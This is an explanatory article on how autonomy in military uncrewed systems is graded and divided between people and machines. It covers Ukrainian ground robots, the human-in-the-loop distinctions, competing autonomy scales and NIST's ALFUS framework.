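# Levels of autonomy in military robots and human-machine teaming

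## How people and military robots divide the work

A military robot, or uncrewed system, consists of a vehicle with no one aboard, its control station and the communication links between them. Armed forces use these vehicles in the air, on land and at sea to carry weapons, watch the enemy, haul supplies or bring back the wounded. How much a person has to do while the robot works varies widely. Some robots need a person to control them the whole way, while others take a destination and work out most of the rest on board.

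In engineering, autonomy is a machine's ability to pursue an assigned goal by sensing, deciding and acting without step-by-step human direction. NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), a glossary that the US standards agency compiled with military engineers, specifies in its definition that a human operator or another system assigns the goals. A level of autonomy is a graded description of how a person and a machine share work and authority. Several organisations have numbered such levels, but a single number for a whole machine conceals a lot, because how they share these can differ between parts of the robot's job.

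Autonomy in ground vehicles lagged well behind autonomy in aircraft for years, and the gap is only starting to close, according to *Ground Robots Are Arriving on the Front Lines* (Hartman, Philips and Panter, 2026). A ground vehicle has to deal with ditches, mud, wire and rubble, sometimes all in the same hundred metres, while an aircraft at cruising height has few obstacles to avoid. Ukraine has nonetheless gone from one-off experiments to thousands of ground robots in about two years, according to Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*. These robots ran 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, according to Defence Ministry figures in *Українські військові встановили рекорд із застосування НРК*, a Ukrainian news report from 24 Канал.

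### One supply run, function by function

Trucks can reach a distribution point in the rear. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, describes how ammunition, water and batteries then move onto pickups, then onto all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles, and finally onto soldiers' backs. Every transfer shrinks the load and leaves a pattern of movement that Russian reconnaissance can spot. Robots cover the last stretch, from the farthest point a conventional vehicle can reach at tolerable risk to the positions beyond it. In Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, roughly 95 percent of robot tasks are logistics or evacuation, and 2 percent are combat.

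Delivering ammunition by robot to a dugout, over five kilometres of cratered track with hostile drones overhead, involves five functions: sensing the surroundings, locating the vehicle, planning a route, moving along it and reporting back. An armed robot adds a sixth, engaging a target. A person can perform any of these functions, or the robot can perform them automatically or autonomously. An automatic function gives a fixed response to a fixed input, as a thermostat does, while an autonomous function selects among several responses according to what the sensors detect. The line between the two is blurry in real products, but the difference matters when the robot meets a situation its designers did not plan for.

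| Function | Manual | Automatic | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A person watches video and spots the crater | A range sensor trips at a set distance | Software builds a model of the surroundings and sorts objects into track, rubble or person |
| Locating itself | A person matches the video to a map | The vehicle reads satellite coordinates | Software switches to landmarks and wheel turns when satellite signals fail |
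| Planning | A person draws the route | The vehicle runs through stored waypoints in order | Software picks a route, and another when rubble blocks the first |
| Moving | A person steers and brakes | A controller holds a set speed | Software steers round an obstacle that no map showed |
| Reporting | A person calls up each reading | The vehicle transmits position and battery charge every few seconds | Software flags that the vehicle is stuck, why, and what it will try next |
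| Engaging, if armed | A person aims and fires | The mount holds the gun on a point that a person chose | Software selects a target and fires |

A robot's level of autonomy can differ across the six rows. It can sit in the right-hand column for moving and the left-hand one for engaging, driving itself to the dugout but leaving a person to aim and fire its gun. The reverse is also possible. Bidochko reports that in July 2026 an uncrewed boat landed a ground robot on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, carrying a remotely operated machine gun with an AI-assisted targeting system. "AI-assisted" can mean that software outlines a likely target on the operator's screen, or that it also tracks the target and aims the gun. The term doesn't indicate whether a person or software steered the vehicle up the beach.

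Not every function has to happen aboard the vehicle. The ground robots that Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade began using in 2024 had no cameras, so an aerial drone flew above each one and the driver steered by the drone's video, according to *The Evolution of Ground Drones* (Hill, 2026). NIST's glossary defines this as teleoperation, because the operator works from sensor feedback. It uses "remote control" only when the operator watches the vehicle directly.

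People can also give instructions at different levels of detail. "Supply these three positions before dawn" sets a mission, "go to the second position" sets a task, and "pass to the left of the culvert" specifies part of the plan for that task. A robot that carries out the third instruction well may be unable to carry out the first, because it would have to work out the order of the stops and what to do if one of them comes under fire.

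### In, on and out of the loop

The table shows who does the work, not who has authority over it. Military writers describe authority by whether a human is in, on or out of "the loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the person has no part once the machine has started.

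The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that US weapons policy draws the same distinctions, classifying weapons by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets rather than by the sophistication of the technology. A guided missile that steers itself to a target a person chose therefore counts as having a human in the loop.

These labels, too, fit single functions better than whole machines. On the supply run, a person might be out of the loop when the robot steers around a crater, on the loop when it chooses a route, and in the loop for any shot. Asking whether the robot has a human in the loop therefore makes sense only for a particular function.

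Being on the loop is the most fragile of these arrangements, because the supervisor needs both a working link and enough time to intervene. If a vehicle is moving at two metres per second and its supervisor needs three seconds to notice a mistake and press stop, it travels six metres first, which may be far enough to reach the crater. If the link drops, the supervisor is out of the loop, regardless of how the system was designed. NIST defines an emergency stop as a command that cuts power to all moving functions and overrides every other control, but an aircraft may be able to use one only on the ground.

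Human-machine teaming is an arrangement in which people and machines do interdependent parts of one task. Nurkin and Siegel (2023), in *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, break it into four elements: the humans, the machines, their interactions, and the interfaces (screens, alerts, controls) between them. They would also count software with no body, such as a program that sorts intelligence images. On the supply run, the team includes more people than the driver. A supervisor may be tracking several vehicles, a mechanic takes over when hardware fails, and the soldiers in the dugout need to know when the robot will arrive and whether it is safe to approach. For that reason, according to NIST's entry on teaming, the machine should readily communicate its goals, progress, next intended action and current problems.

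### One vehicle or many

Everything so far concerns autonomy aboard a single vehicle, which can exist without software that coordinates many vehicles, and vice versa. A dispatch program could assign twenty supply robots to twenty routes, space them out and send a replacement when a mine destroys one, while a person steers each robot by joystick. Twenty self-driving robots could also set out with no shared plan and jam up at the same bridge. In NIST's example of coordination, two unrelated vehicles negotiate which one crosses a bridge first. In full collaboration, vehicles also share data, such as their positions and a common picture of the area, to perform one task.

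We can learn little about how people and robots divide the work from the number of robots used. 24 Канал mentions an assault near Lyman in which Ukrainian troops used 28 ground robots. Either 28 drivers talking over a radio or one planner with very good software could carry out such an attack. In the "loyal wingman" concept for combat aircraft, which Nurkin and Siegel describe, one pilot directs the tasks of a handful of uncrewed aircraft flying ahead. This requires software to fly the uncrewed aircraft and software to keep them apart, since the pilot cannot fly them too and has little attention to spare for their spacing.

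### Why forces want more autonomy, and what holds them back

The most immediate reason to give a robot some autonomy is that it can lose contact with its driver. Hill notes that enemy jamming or high ground could cut the radio signal to Khartiia's early robots. A cable avoids jamming, but the vehicle can go only as far as the cable reaches. Bidochko describes an evacuation near Pokrovsk in March 2026 in which a Bizon robot drove about 12 kilometres each way, over 12 hours, to fetch a wounded soldier along a route too heavily mined and exposed for a conventional vehicle. A drone hit the robot and it briefly lost communications, but the soldier survived. During such a gap, a robot has a better chance if it can keep to a track or back up to where it last had a signal, instead of stopping where another drone can see it. The same reasoning applies to weapons, and the Congressional Research Service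 says the expected benefit of autonomy there is being able to operate without reliable communications.

Operators are scarce as well. October's 31,398 missions come to just over 1,000 a day. If each took one driver three hours, which is only a guess, that would be about 3,000 hours of driving a day. Drivers also need training, rest and a safe place to work. An operator watching a delayed video feed reacts late, and some threats, such as an incoming drone, leave a few seconds at most to respond.

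Officials and commanders tend to give danger to crews as their first reason for using robots. Taking the crew out of the vehicle removes most of that danger, and even a crude remote-controlled cart does this. Autonomy adds a smaller benefit by letting the operator sit further back or look after more vehicles. The benefit of removing the crew is still large. By Bidochko's account, one Ukrainian soldier spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. Six robots sent to fetch the soldier were destroyed, and the seventh completed a 64-kilometre mission and brought the soldier out alive. Without robots, rescue teams would have had to cross the same ground. According to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, Ukraine says that its strikes on Russian supply robots have pushed Russian troops and armour back into supply runs.

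But robots can also make errors, and the harm depends heavily on what the robot is doing. If an empty cart drives into a ditch, the loss is only financial, but if the cart is carrying a casualty, that person may die. Nurkin and Siegel warn that a resupply robot's cargo can be much less expendable than the robot. Commanders may also lose control of a robot that keeps operating without a communications link, because they cannot tell it when the plan has changed.

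Autonomy also makes it harder to assign responsibility. If a hand-driven robot runs over a friendly soldier, investigators start with the driver, but if software was steering, they have to look at the officer who sent the robot, the company that wrote the code and whoever judged it fit for that road. Objections to autonomy are stronger for weapons. The Congressional Research Service reports that around 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organisations have called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, citing operational risk, accountability and the law-of-war duties to spare civilians. The US government does not support a ban, and argued in a 2018 paper that automated targeting can strike more accurately and with less harm to civilians. Neither position has much bearing on whether a cart may steer itself around a crater, which is a strong argument for deciding how much autonomy to allow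 separately for each function.

### Widening a machine's freedom in stages

Many proposals for managing these risks start the machine on a narrow job in an easy place, then widen its freedom, by task and by environment, as evidence accumulates. A supply robot might begin as what NIST calls a robotic follower, retracing a safe route that a lead vehicle has just driven. The human driver in front does most of the seeing and judging. The robot might next drive a familiar rear road alone in daylight, then at night, then on tracks within reach of enemy drones. Firing could stay manual throughout. A run of failures, for instance in snow, can also be a reason to reduce the robot's freedom again.

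The boundary that moves in this process is the operating envelope, meaning the tasks, terrain, weather, threats and communications for which a machine has been shown to work. Within that envelope, reliability is the probability that a system performs as required under stated conditions. If a robot completes 99 of 100 runs on a dry road, its reliability in a flooded field is still unknown. Small failure rates also add up across functions. If sensing, locating, planning, moving and reporting each succeed on 99 percent of runs, and fail independently, all five succeed on about 95 percent of runs.

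A robot's operating envelope is hard to define in war because the enemy is part of it. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026) reports more than 500 Russian ground robots destroyed or knocked out in August alone. The totals are uncertain. Vivdych contrasts the claim of over 4,000 hits in 2026 with the General Staff's separate tally of 3,213 since 2022. A route that was safe enough in spring may be under constant drone watch by August, in which case a record from spring is little help in judging it.

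Introducing autonomy in stages separates three questions that discussions of military autonomy often confuse: what a machine can do, what it has been shown to do reliably, and what it is permitted to do. A robot that crosses a minefield once on a test range has shown that it can do so. Showing that it can do so reliably takes repeated trials under recorded conditions, which high mission totals may not provide. Ukraine's monthly counts show that ground robots are useful in very large numbers, but they do not separate the kilometres driven by software from those driven by a person, so they cannot establish how reliable the software is. The people with authority over a machine decide what it is permitted to do, and they may permit less or more than the evidence supports. A force may forbid a well-tested gun from firing without approval because it wants a person to answer for each shot. It may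 also send a barely tested cart down a dangerous road because the alternative is sending a soldier on foot.

US weapons policy formally separates testing from approval. According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy requires covered weapons to be tested in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. Senior officials must also review certain systems and approve them before development and again before fielding. If a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again. A software update can therefore extend what a robot can do while making part of its test record obsolete.

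## Scales that grade autonomy, and the case against them

A military force that wants to give a robot more freedom in stages needs a way to describe those stages. Since the late 1970s, the usual way has been a numbered scale that runs from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything. *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) reviews more than a dozen such scales, from fields including surgery, factory work and flying. The scales look alike but don't all measure the same thing, and in 2012 a committee advising the Pentagon called for an end to them.

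### The main scales

The best-known scale comes from underwater work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, looked at how people control the arms and sensors of undersea vehicles from a distance. They described ten ways in which a person and a computer could share a decision:

1. The person does the whole job, up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
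2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not carry it out.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did.
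8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the person.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person.

In military terms, a person is in the loop at levels 1 to 5, on the loop at level 6, and out of the loop from level 7 up. The steps between levels vary a lot in size. If the operator doesn't answer, the computer does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6, which is a big change if the action is firing a weapon. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the computer reports afterwards.

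A job usually involves more than a single decision, so *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. Each function gets its own level, so a machine has a profile instead of one number. A supply robot would have the profile high, high, low, high if it gathered and analysed camera images with no help, left the driver to choose between two routes, and then drove the chosen route by itself.

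To apply the model, the designer picks a provisional level of automation for each function and assesses how that level would affect the operator's workload, grasp of the situation, alertness to the machine's errors and manual skill. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how harmful a wrong action would be, and adjusts the level. Parasuraman and colleagues were wary of high levels for decisions in risky, fast-changing settings, even where they would accept high levels for gathering information.

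Clough's *Metrics, Schmetrics!* (2002) describes the Autonomous Control Levels, a scale the US Air Force Research Laboratory devised for uncrewed aircraft. According to *The Autonomy Question* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the team took its measure from the study of human performance because the laboratory's algorithms were meant to replace a pilot's decisions. It chose the OODA loop, a pilot's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Level 0 is a remotely piloted aircraft. At level 1 the aircraft executes a preplanned mission, at level 2 the mission can change in flight, at level 3 the aircraft responds robustly to faults and events, and at level 4 it adapts to them. Levels 5 and 6 cover coordination and then cooperation among several aircraft. Levels 7 to 9 add growing understanding of the battlespace, eventually across a whole swarm, and level 10 is full autonomy.

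Around the middle levels, Clough's scale switches from grading one aircraft to grading a group. Baker and Phillips (2025) object in a companion paper, *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy*, that this implies each aircraft must reach level 4 or 5 alone before it can join a group, whereas a cluster of satellites may include simple members that still do an important job. Young (2007), who wanted a way to weigh the costs and benefits of autonomy in NASA's aircraft research, found the levels too numerous and the differences between them too fine, and the NASA programme adopted a simpler set.

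The Pentagon's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* (2011) had only four levels. In a human-operated system, a person makes every decision. A human-delegated system performs particular functions, such as engine control, once a person switches them on. A human-supervised system can start actions in response to what it senses, but only within the task a person has given it. A fully autonomous system turns a person's goals into tasks and performs them without further interaction, although a person can still step in during an emergency or change the goals.

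Baker and Phillips modelled their own six-level scale for satellites on the ones for cars and aircraft. Phillips works at the laboratory that produced Clough's levels. At level 0, controllers on the ground command everything except the satellite's switch to a safe mode when something goes wrong. At level 1, the satellite keeps the ground informed about its condition and surroundings. At level 2, it forecasts risks and proposes remedies but cannot carry them out. At level 3, it carries out those remedies without approval and proposes mission plans, which still need approval. At level 4, it makes and executes mission plans and reports the results. At level 5, it also sets the mission's parameters, and the ground checks on it occasionally.

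Level 3 on this scale combines two functions, repairing faults and planning missions, with different amounts of authority for each. A satellite that could plan its own missions but needed permission to repair itself would not clearly fit any level. The top levels also differ between scales. In the 2011 roadmap, people still give a fully autonomous system its goals. A level 5 satellite comes close to choosing its own, which goes beyond NIST's definition of autonomy.

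### One munition on three scales

Weapons make the problem easy to see, because their functions often differ sharply in autonomy. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) lists four functions: mobility, navigation, targeting and the trigger. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers itself, and sometimes navigates, but it does not choose its target. Samsung's SGR-1 sentry gun finds targets with motion detectors, but its other functions are not autonomous. It is hard to say which weapon is more autonomous.

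A loitering munition is a drone that waits over an area before striking. Suppose a crew launches one towards a search area, where its software flies it in a stored pattern. The crew can send it to a new area by radio. The munition cannot adjust its flying after damage, and it has no contact with other munitions. Its camera software looks for vehicles, labels one as a tank and proposes it as a target. If the operator approves the target, the munition dives and steers itself to it.

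Another imaginary version of the munition has no radio, and its software makes it dive on the first vehicle it labels as a tank. The placings below are judgements that another rater could dispute.

| Scale | What the level depends on | With radio and approval | Without radio or approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, for the decision to strike | Who has the final say, and what the person learns | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
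| Clough | How much of a pilot's skill the software replaces, alone and in a group | 2, on a scale from 0 to 10 | 1, on a scale from 0 to 10 |
| 2011 roadmap | How general the person's instructions can be | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The original munition sits in the middle of one scale, near the bottom of another and near the top of the last. Removing its radio moves it up two of the scales and down the other, so the scales differ by more than their units. Its software senses and flies exactly as well as before. The munition drops on Clough's scale because it has lost an ability, since nobody can redirect it any more. It rises on Sheridan and Verplank's scale because it has gained authority over the strike, though the fit is poor because that scale has no level for a machine that cannot report at all.

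Averaging over functions would not help, because the levels are ordered but have no fixed distance between them, so their average has no clear meaning. Suppose the original munition scores 7 for searching, 7 for tracking, 5 for deciding to strike and 7 for diving on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The average of 6.5 falls between level 6, where a person can veto the action, and level 7, where a person only hears about it later, even though the operator has to approve every strike.

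### The advice to abandon levels

The Defense Science Board is a federal committee that independently advises the US Secretary of Defense. A year after the roadmap appeared, its report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the Pentagon stop using levels of autonomy. The board had reviewed many of the Pentagon-funded studies on the subject and concluded that the studies did little to help anyone design a system.

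According to the board, a machine can be at several levels at once, one for each function it is performing, and these levels change during the mission. Sheridan had offered his levels as a way to describe who was doing what at a given moment. The board thought that programme offices had misread them as a series of milestones, as though each level were harder to engineer than the one below and a vehicle would stay at one level for the whole mission.

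The board blamed this misreading for bad designs. Developers working towards a milestone build the functions on the list and pay less attention to the displays and tools that let an operator check whether the machine is still doing what the mission needs. The resulting system is brittle, meaning it copes badly with conditions its designers did not expect, and the force has to add people to cover the gaps. The board also thought that levels added to commanders' fears of a machine with no limits. It argued that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is. It also criticized the time and money that the services, and even groups within one service, had spent on competing definitions.

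The board proposed replacing levels with a framework that examines a design from three views. The "cognitive echelon" view lists the thinking that people do at each rank. The operator of a vehicle controls its movement and sensors, a section leader plans the mission and coordinates several vehicles, and a mission commander assesses the whole situation and prepares for contingencies. Designers can give each of these jobs to a person, to software or to both. The timeline view considers how to divide the jobs at the start, middle and end of a mission, since an arrangement that works well for cruising may work badly for landing. The third view covers trade-offs that affect the whole system.

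The board's remarks on small drones show how such an inventory can reveal improvements even if nobody knows the drone's level of autonomy. Two soldiers often operated one drone; one flew it and the other watched the raw video. Both jobs were still manual, although existing software could plan a search path from the terrain and the camera's field of view, and could alert the operator to likely objects. With that software, one part-time operator could have handled several drones.

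The trade-offs are where the board expected designers to be caught out, and it named five:

- Software that gives the best result in expected conditions may adapt badly to surprises.
- A planner that saves computing effort by relying on assumptions may keep following a plan after those assumptions have stopped being true.
- Spreading decisions across many units lets each act on local conditions, but can make coordination expensive.
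- A detailed view of one place can distract people from the wider picture, or bury them in data.
- Delegation that suits a short-term goal can damage a long-term one, especially if it is unclear who answers for what.

The board took its examples from the Pentagon's drone patrols. Planners had expected to maintain 20 patrols, but demand rose to 85 around-the-clock patrols. It was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single patrol. Data from the Predator, an armed surveillance drone, raised the number of analysts needed by 30 percent, yet only 5 percent of the data reached soldiers on foot. But the board also wanted more automation in places. It estimated that letting the Predator take off and land by itself could save 30 percent of operating costs.

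These figures are a good reason to think about the whole crew before adding a function to a machine, but they are weaker evidence against using levels. The board's case includes no comparison of programmes with and without a scale, and the Predator could have overloaded its analysts either way. The argument that one machine can be at several levels at once is much stronger, because it follows from how missions work, not from what went wrong in a particular programme.

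### Seven myths

Bradshaw, Hoffman, Johnson and colleagues (2013) extended the criticism in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. Their co-author David Woods is also one of the researchers the Defense Science Board drew on most, so the two critiques are not independent.

One of the seven myths is that autonomy has a single dimension. Bradshaw and colleagues separate self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, its freedom to choose what it does. A single scale cannot show both, because a machine can have a lot of one and little of the other. A robot that could cross a minefield alone but has to wait for permission is self-sufficient without being self-directed. The munition with no radio has a lot of freedom but little ability to use it well.

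One argument for levels of autonomy is that they give a scientific basis for planning how to develop autonomous systems. Bradshaw and colleagues reply that the levels do not form a true order. Giving a machine one function is not always a step up from giving it another, and a machine that needs no help in one setting may need constant help in another. They also reject the ideas that autonomy is a "widget" an engineer can bolt on to a vehicle and that an autonomous system is autonomous in every task and situation.

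The last three myths are that full autonomy would end the need for people and machines to work together, that a more autonomous machine simply replaces or multiplies human effort, and that full autonomy is both possible and always desirable. Bradshaw and colleagues' most useful objection is to the idea of simple replacement. When a machine takes over a job, the people around it get new jobs, such as checking its output or working out why it stopped, often when they are already busy. A supply robot that drives itself may free its driver for most of the night, then need help at the same time as another robot.

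### The defence

Endsley (2018), in *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design*, defended levels, arguing that they describe a choice designers cannot avoid. For each function, designers must decide whether the software will advise, act once a person approves, or act alone. Even designers who dislike scales make this choice, though they may not notice it. Endsley did not claim that the level determines everything else about a design, such as how well the interface lets people follow what the machine is doing.

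Some experimental evidence also supports the scales. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments. As automation took over more of the work, people generally did better while it functioned and worse when it failed. The losses were most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions. If that pattern holds, a level is informative, at least when it refers to a particular function.

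Kaber (2018) is harder to count as a defender. Kaber and Endsley had published a ten-level scale in 1999, and Kaber's 2018 paper opened a special issue on how well research on people and automation was serving designers, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. But the paper criticized the evidence, and Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with much of that criticism in a published reply. They wrote that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and called the mismatch between the predictions and real-life observations frustrating. They also supported Kaber's proposals to study the problems designers face in real workplaces and to consider a wider range of models. So Kaber wanted to repair the approach, a position quite different from both Endsley's and the board's.

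In much of this dispute, the two sides are discussing different things. The board and Bradshaw's group were mainly attacking the use of a single number for a whole vehicle and plans that treat the numbers as milestones, while Endsley was defending levels for individual functions. Parasuraman and colleagues had already avoided the cruder mistakes in 2000 by grading functions separately and starting from the premise that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Researchers still disagree about whether even these finer levels can predict how trained crews perform outside a laboratory. The experimental evidence is encouraging, but there is much less evidence from real control rooms and cockpits.

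### Where a number still helps

Some organisations have continued to use numbered levels of autonomy despite advice to drop them. Bornstein (2015) opened a Pentagon briefing, *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, with the board's framework. But the Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Panel's *Autonomy and Automation*, a working paper for the UN's civil aviation agency, proposes describing automation by system, task and context while also announcing plans for a set of levels. Newman (2020), in *Coming to Terms*, was still telling aviation readers that levels of autonomy are unsound.

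A level is useful for design if it refers to one function in one phase of a mission. "The operator must approve the strike" is a requirement that an engineer can implement and a tester can check, and calling it level 5 does no harm. The Defense Science Board's framework is better for identifying the functions, particularly those of planners and commanders, which a scale for vehicles leaves out. Designers can use the framework to list the functions and the levels to describe how far to automate each one, although the board did not present them that way.

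Scales also help people who need only a rough idea of how autonomous a system is. Baker and Phillips intend theirs for lawmakers, officials and the public, and concede that it offers little help to designers. But a rough idea can mislead. *Beyond the Buzzwords* (2025), an article from the Royal Australian Air Force (RAAF), describes the MQ-28A Ghost Bat, an uncrewed aircraft that flies with crewed ones, without giving it a number. The aircraft is highly automated in flying and sensing, but it cannot make lethal decisions independently. A minister would learn more from that one sentence than from a rating such as level 3.

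The Mitchell Institute's *Beyond Pixie Dust* (2022) sorts an uncrewed aircraft's functions into core ones (flying and navigating), mission ones (such as managing sensors and releasing weapons) and teaming ones (working with other aircraft). It grades features from 1 to 5, so an aircraft could score high for flying and low for releasing weapons.

Buyers have a stronger need for fixed terms. NIST pointed out in an early draft of its framework that the Air Force laboratory and the Army Science Board each had a set of levels, and that agencies need standard definitions when they specify what a system must do. A contract that specified only "level 4" would be almost impossible to enforce, because the term means a computer that picks an action for a person to take on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, an aircraft that adapts to faults on Clough's, and full autonomy in the 2011 roadmap. *Concept for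 an Aeronautical Design Standard (ADS)* (2020) has a more workable approach for military aircraft. It ties the level of autonomy to how much supervision the aircraft needs before people can trust it, and breaks the job into task elements, each with an objective, a description and performance standards that a supplier can pass or fail.

Autonomy scales fail when the top level is treated as the goal for every system. Pentagon roadmaps have often pictured a steady progression from remote control to true robots, and War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* questions what "fully autonomous" would mean. Sheridan and Verplank's list shows why a higher level is a poor goal in itself. From level 7 to level 9, the machine gains no skill, and the person hears less about what it did. No commander would think a supply robot had improved because it used to report every delivery and now reports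 only when its software decides to. A finished design can stay at level 5 for firing and level 7 for steering.

Stages can still work without a ranked scale if each one names a function and the conditions in which it must work. The existing scales are little help in defining those conditions. Baker and Phillips found that none of the scales they reviewed explicitly accounted for the complexity of the system, its surroundings or its task, and they left complexity out of their own scale for the time being. A cart that steers itself along an empty road can therefore have the same level as one that steers itself through rubble under fire. NIST's later framework, however, rates the mission and the environment as well as independence from people.

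## Rating autonomy by mission and environment

The Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) framework rates a robot separately on the difficulty of its mission, the difficulty of its surroundings and its independence from people. NIST illustrates the need for all three ratings with a washing machine, which runs a whole cycle without help but is not very autonomous.

### Who built ALFUS, and why

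A working group sponsored by NIST began the framework in July 2003, at a meeting of people from more than 20 US military and civilian government organisations. Huang, Pavek and colleagues (2007) explain in *Characterizing Unmanned System Autonomy* that practitioners had different perceptions and expectations of unmanned systems. Military users had struggled for years to specify how much autonomy they wanted in terms that developers could build to and testers could check.

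In 2004 the group brought in the US Army's Future Combat Systems programme, which planned the Pentagon's largest family of robots and needed definitions for its requirements. This gave the framework a military slant. The framework's list of factors that make a mission complex includes rules of engagement, adversaries and the need to stay hidden.

Volume II of the framework, dated December 2007, explains how to rate a robot. By then the group had renamed what it was measuring from "level of autonomy" to "contextual autonomous capability", which consists of the missions a robot can perform, the environments in which it can perform them, and how independent of people it can be while doing so. In ALFUS, "level of autonomy" now refers only to this independence.

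### The three axes

Mission complexity depends partly on how many subtasks and decisions a mission involves. Other metrics include how closely the robot must collaborate with others, how much of the mission it can perform without a plan made in advance, and how far ahead it must understand the situation. A mission for one vehicle can still be complex, as in NIST's examples of driving through busy traffic and finding one person in a large city.

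The group tried two ways of measuring environmental complexity. One is a ratio:

environmental complexity = number of possible choices ÷ number of correct choices

In a flat, empty field, every direction is acceptable and the ratio is 1. If a robot could take 20 headings and only 4 of them lead onwards, the ratio is 5. If none do, the ratio is infinite. But the ratio doesn't measure how hard it is to carry out a correct choice. A railway and a tunnel through rubble can both score 1, so NIST added grades of difficulty. For example, a bridge only 5 percent wider than the vehicle counts as highly restrictive.

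The other way is to score individual features of the environment, including soil, slope, weather, obstacles per square kilometre, electromagnetic interference and enemy fire.

The simplest metric for human independence is the share of mission time that an operator spends interacting with the robot. Other metrics are the share of the plan that people prepare beforehand, the operator's workload, and whether the robot contacts the right person on its own initiative. Evaluators can also consider how detailed people's instructions are, from assigning a whole mission to controlling individual motors.

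### From subtask scores to a summary

NIST's procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the metrics that apply and give each a weight.
2. Break the mission into tasks and subtasks, until they are detailed enough to score.
3. Score the lowest-level subtasks on each metric.
4. Combine those scores into scores for the larger tasks and then the mission, usually by weighted averaging. Evaluators can also score the larger tasks directly.

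NIST illustrates the arithmetic with a route reconnaissance mission. One subtask, moving to a position at a safe distance, scores 6 on a metric weighted 1 and 8 on a metric weighted 1.2. Its composite score is (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) ÷ 2 = 7.8.

This method divides by the number of metrics, whereas an ordinary weighted average would divide by the total weight of 2.2 and give about 7.1. A score can therefore exceed the top of its scale, since two scores of 10 would combine to make 11 with these weights. NIST left open whether weights should add up to a fixed total. Until it had guidelines, it advised using only weights of 1 for relevant metrics and 0 for irrelevant ones, which keeps scores within the scale.

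Each axis receives a score, and NIST describes bands on a scale from 0 to 10 to help people interpret it. For human independence, levels 1 to 3 mean that a person interacts with the robot for 66 to 95 percent of the time and gives it waypoints. At levels 4 to 6, the person interacts with it for 36 to 65 percent of the time and approves decisions. At levels 7 to 9, interaction takes up 6 to 35 percent of the time and the person sets only strategic goals. Each programme can define its own levels from these descriptions. The three scores can also be combined into one number, but the group generally thought this oversimplified things.

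### The same robot on a road and in a forest

Suppose a supply robot has to take ammunition to a dugout. The mission has three subtasks: driving the route, getting round blockages and handing over the load. On the first run, the robot uses a paved road in daylight. On the second, it crosses wet forest while the enemy jams radio and satellite signals. It trails a cable on both runs, so the operator can always take over.

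The operator is busy for 6 of the road run's 60 minutes (10 percent) and 105 of the forest run's 150 minutes (70 percent). Those shares fall in the bands for levels 7 to 9 and levels 1 to 3, respectively. The scores below are invented, and all weights are 1.

| Axis | Subtask scores, paved road | Average | Subtask scores, wet forest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission complexity | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 |
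| Environmental complexity | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 8, 9, 7 | 8 |
| Human independence | 9, 8, 7 | 8 | 2, 1, 3 | 2 |
| Sum of the averages | | 14 | | 14 |

The robot has the same hardware and software on both runs, but its independence score falls from 8 to 2. A commander can tell that the robot needs little help on the road and a full-time driver in the forest. NIST suggests that risk grows with the gap between what a mission requires and what the robot can do, on any axis. If one operator had to look after several robots in the forest, the mission might require an independence score of 6. This robot would fall 4 short, and a good score on another axis wouldn't make up for it.

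However, the sum is 14 in both places. An appendix to Volume II sketches another way to add the levels, in which levels 1 to 3 count as 1, levels 4 to 6 as 2, and levels 7 to 9 as 3. That gives 2 + 1 + 3 on the road and 2 + 3 + 1 in the forest, so the robot is at level 6 in both. NIST offered this as a hypothesis, but *Synthetic Ground Truth Generation for Evaluating Generative Policy Models* (2019) presents the sum as the way to obtain an ALFUS level.

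The separate scores can also mislead. The 8 for environmental complexity describes the forest, and the operator deserves much of the credit for getting the robot through it. If the cable snapped, the operator's share of the time would drop towards zero because the operator could no longer control the robot. A robot stuck in a ditch would then score as very independent on the time-based measure, unless the evaluators counted only completed missions.

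### Where the method is weak

The choice of weights can change which result scores higher. If a programme averages the three axes and doubles the weight of human independence, the supply robot scores 5.5 on the road and 4 in the forest. If it doubles the weight of environmental complexity, the robot scores 4 on the road and 5.5 in the forest. Either choice is defensible, and NIST had no comprehensive guidelines for choosing the weights.

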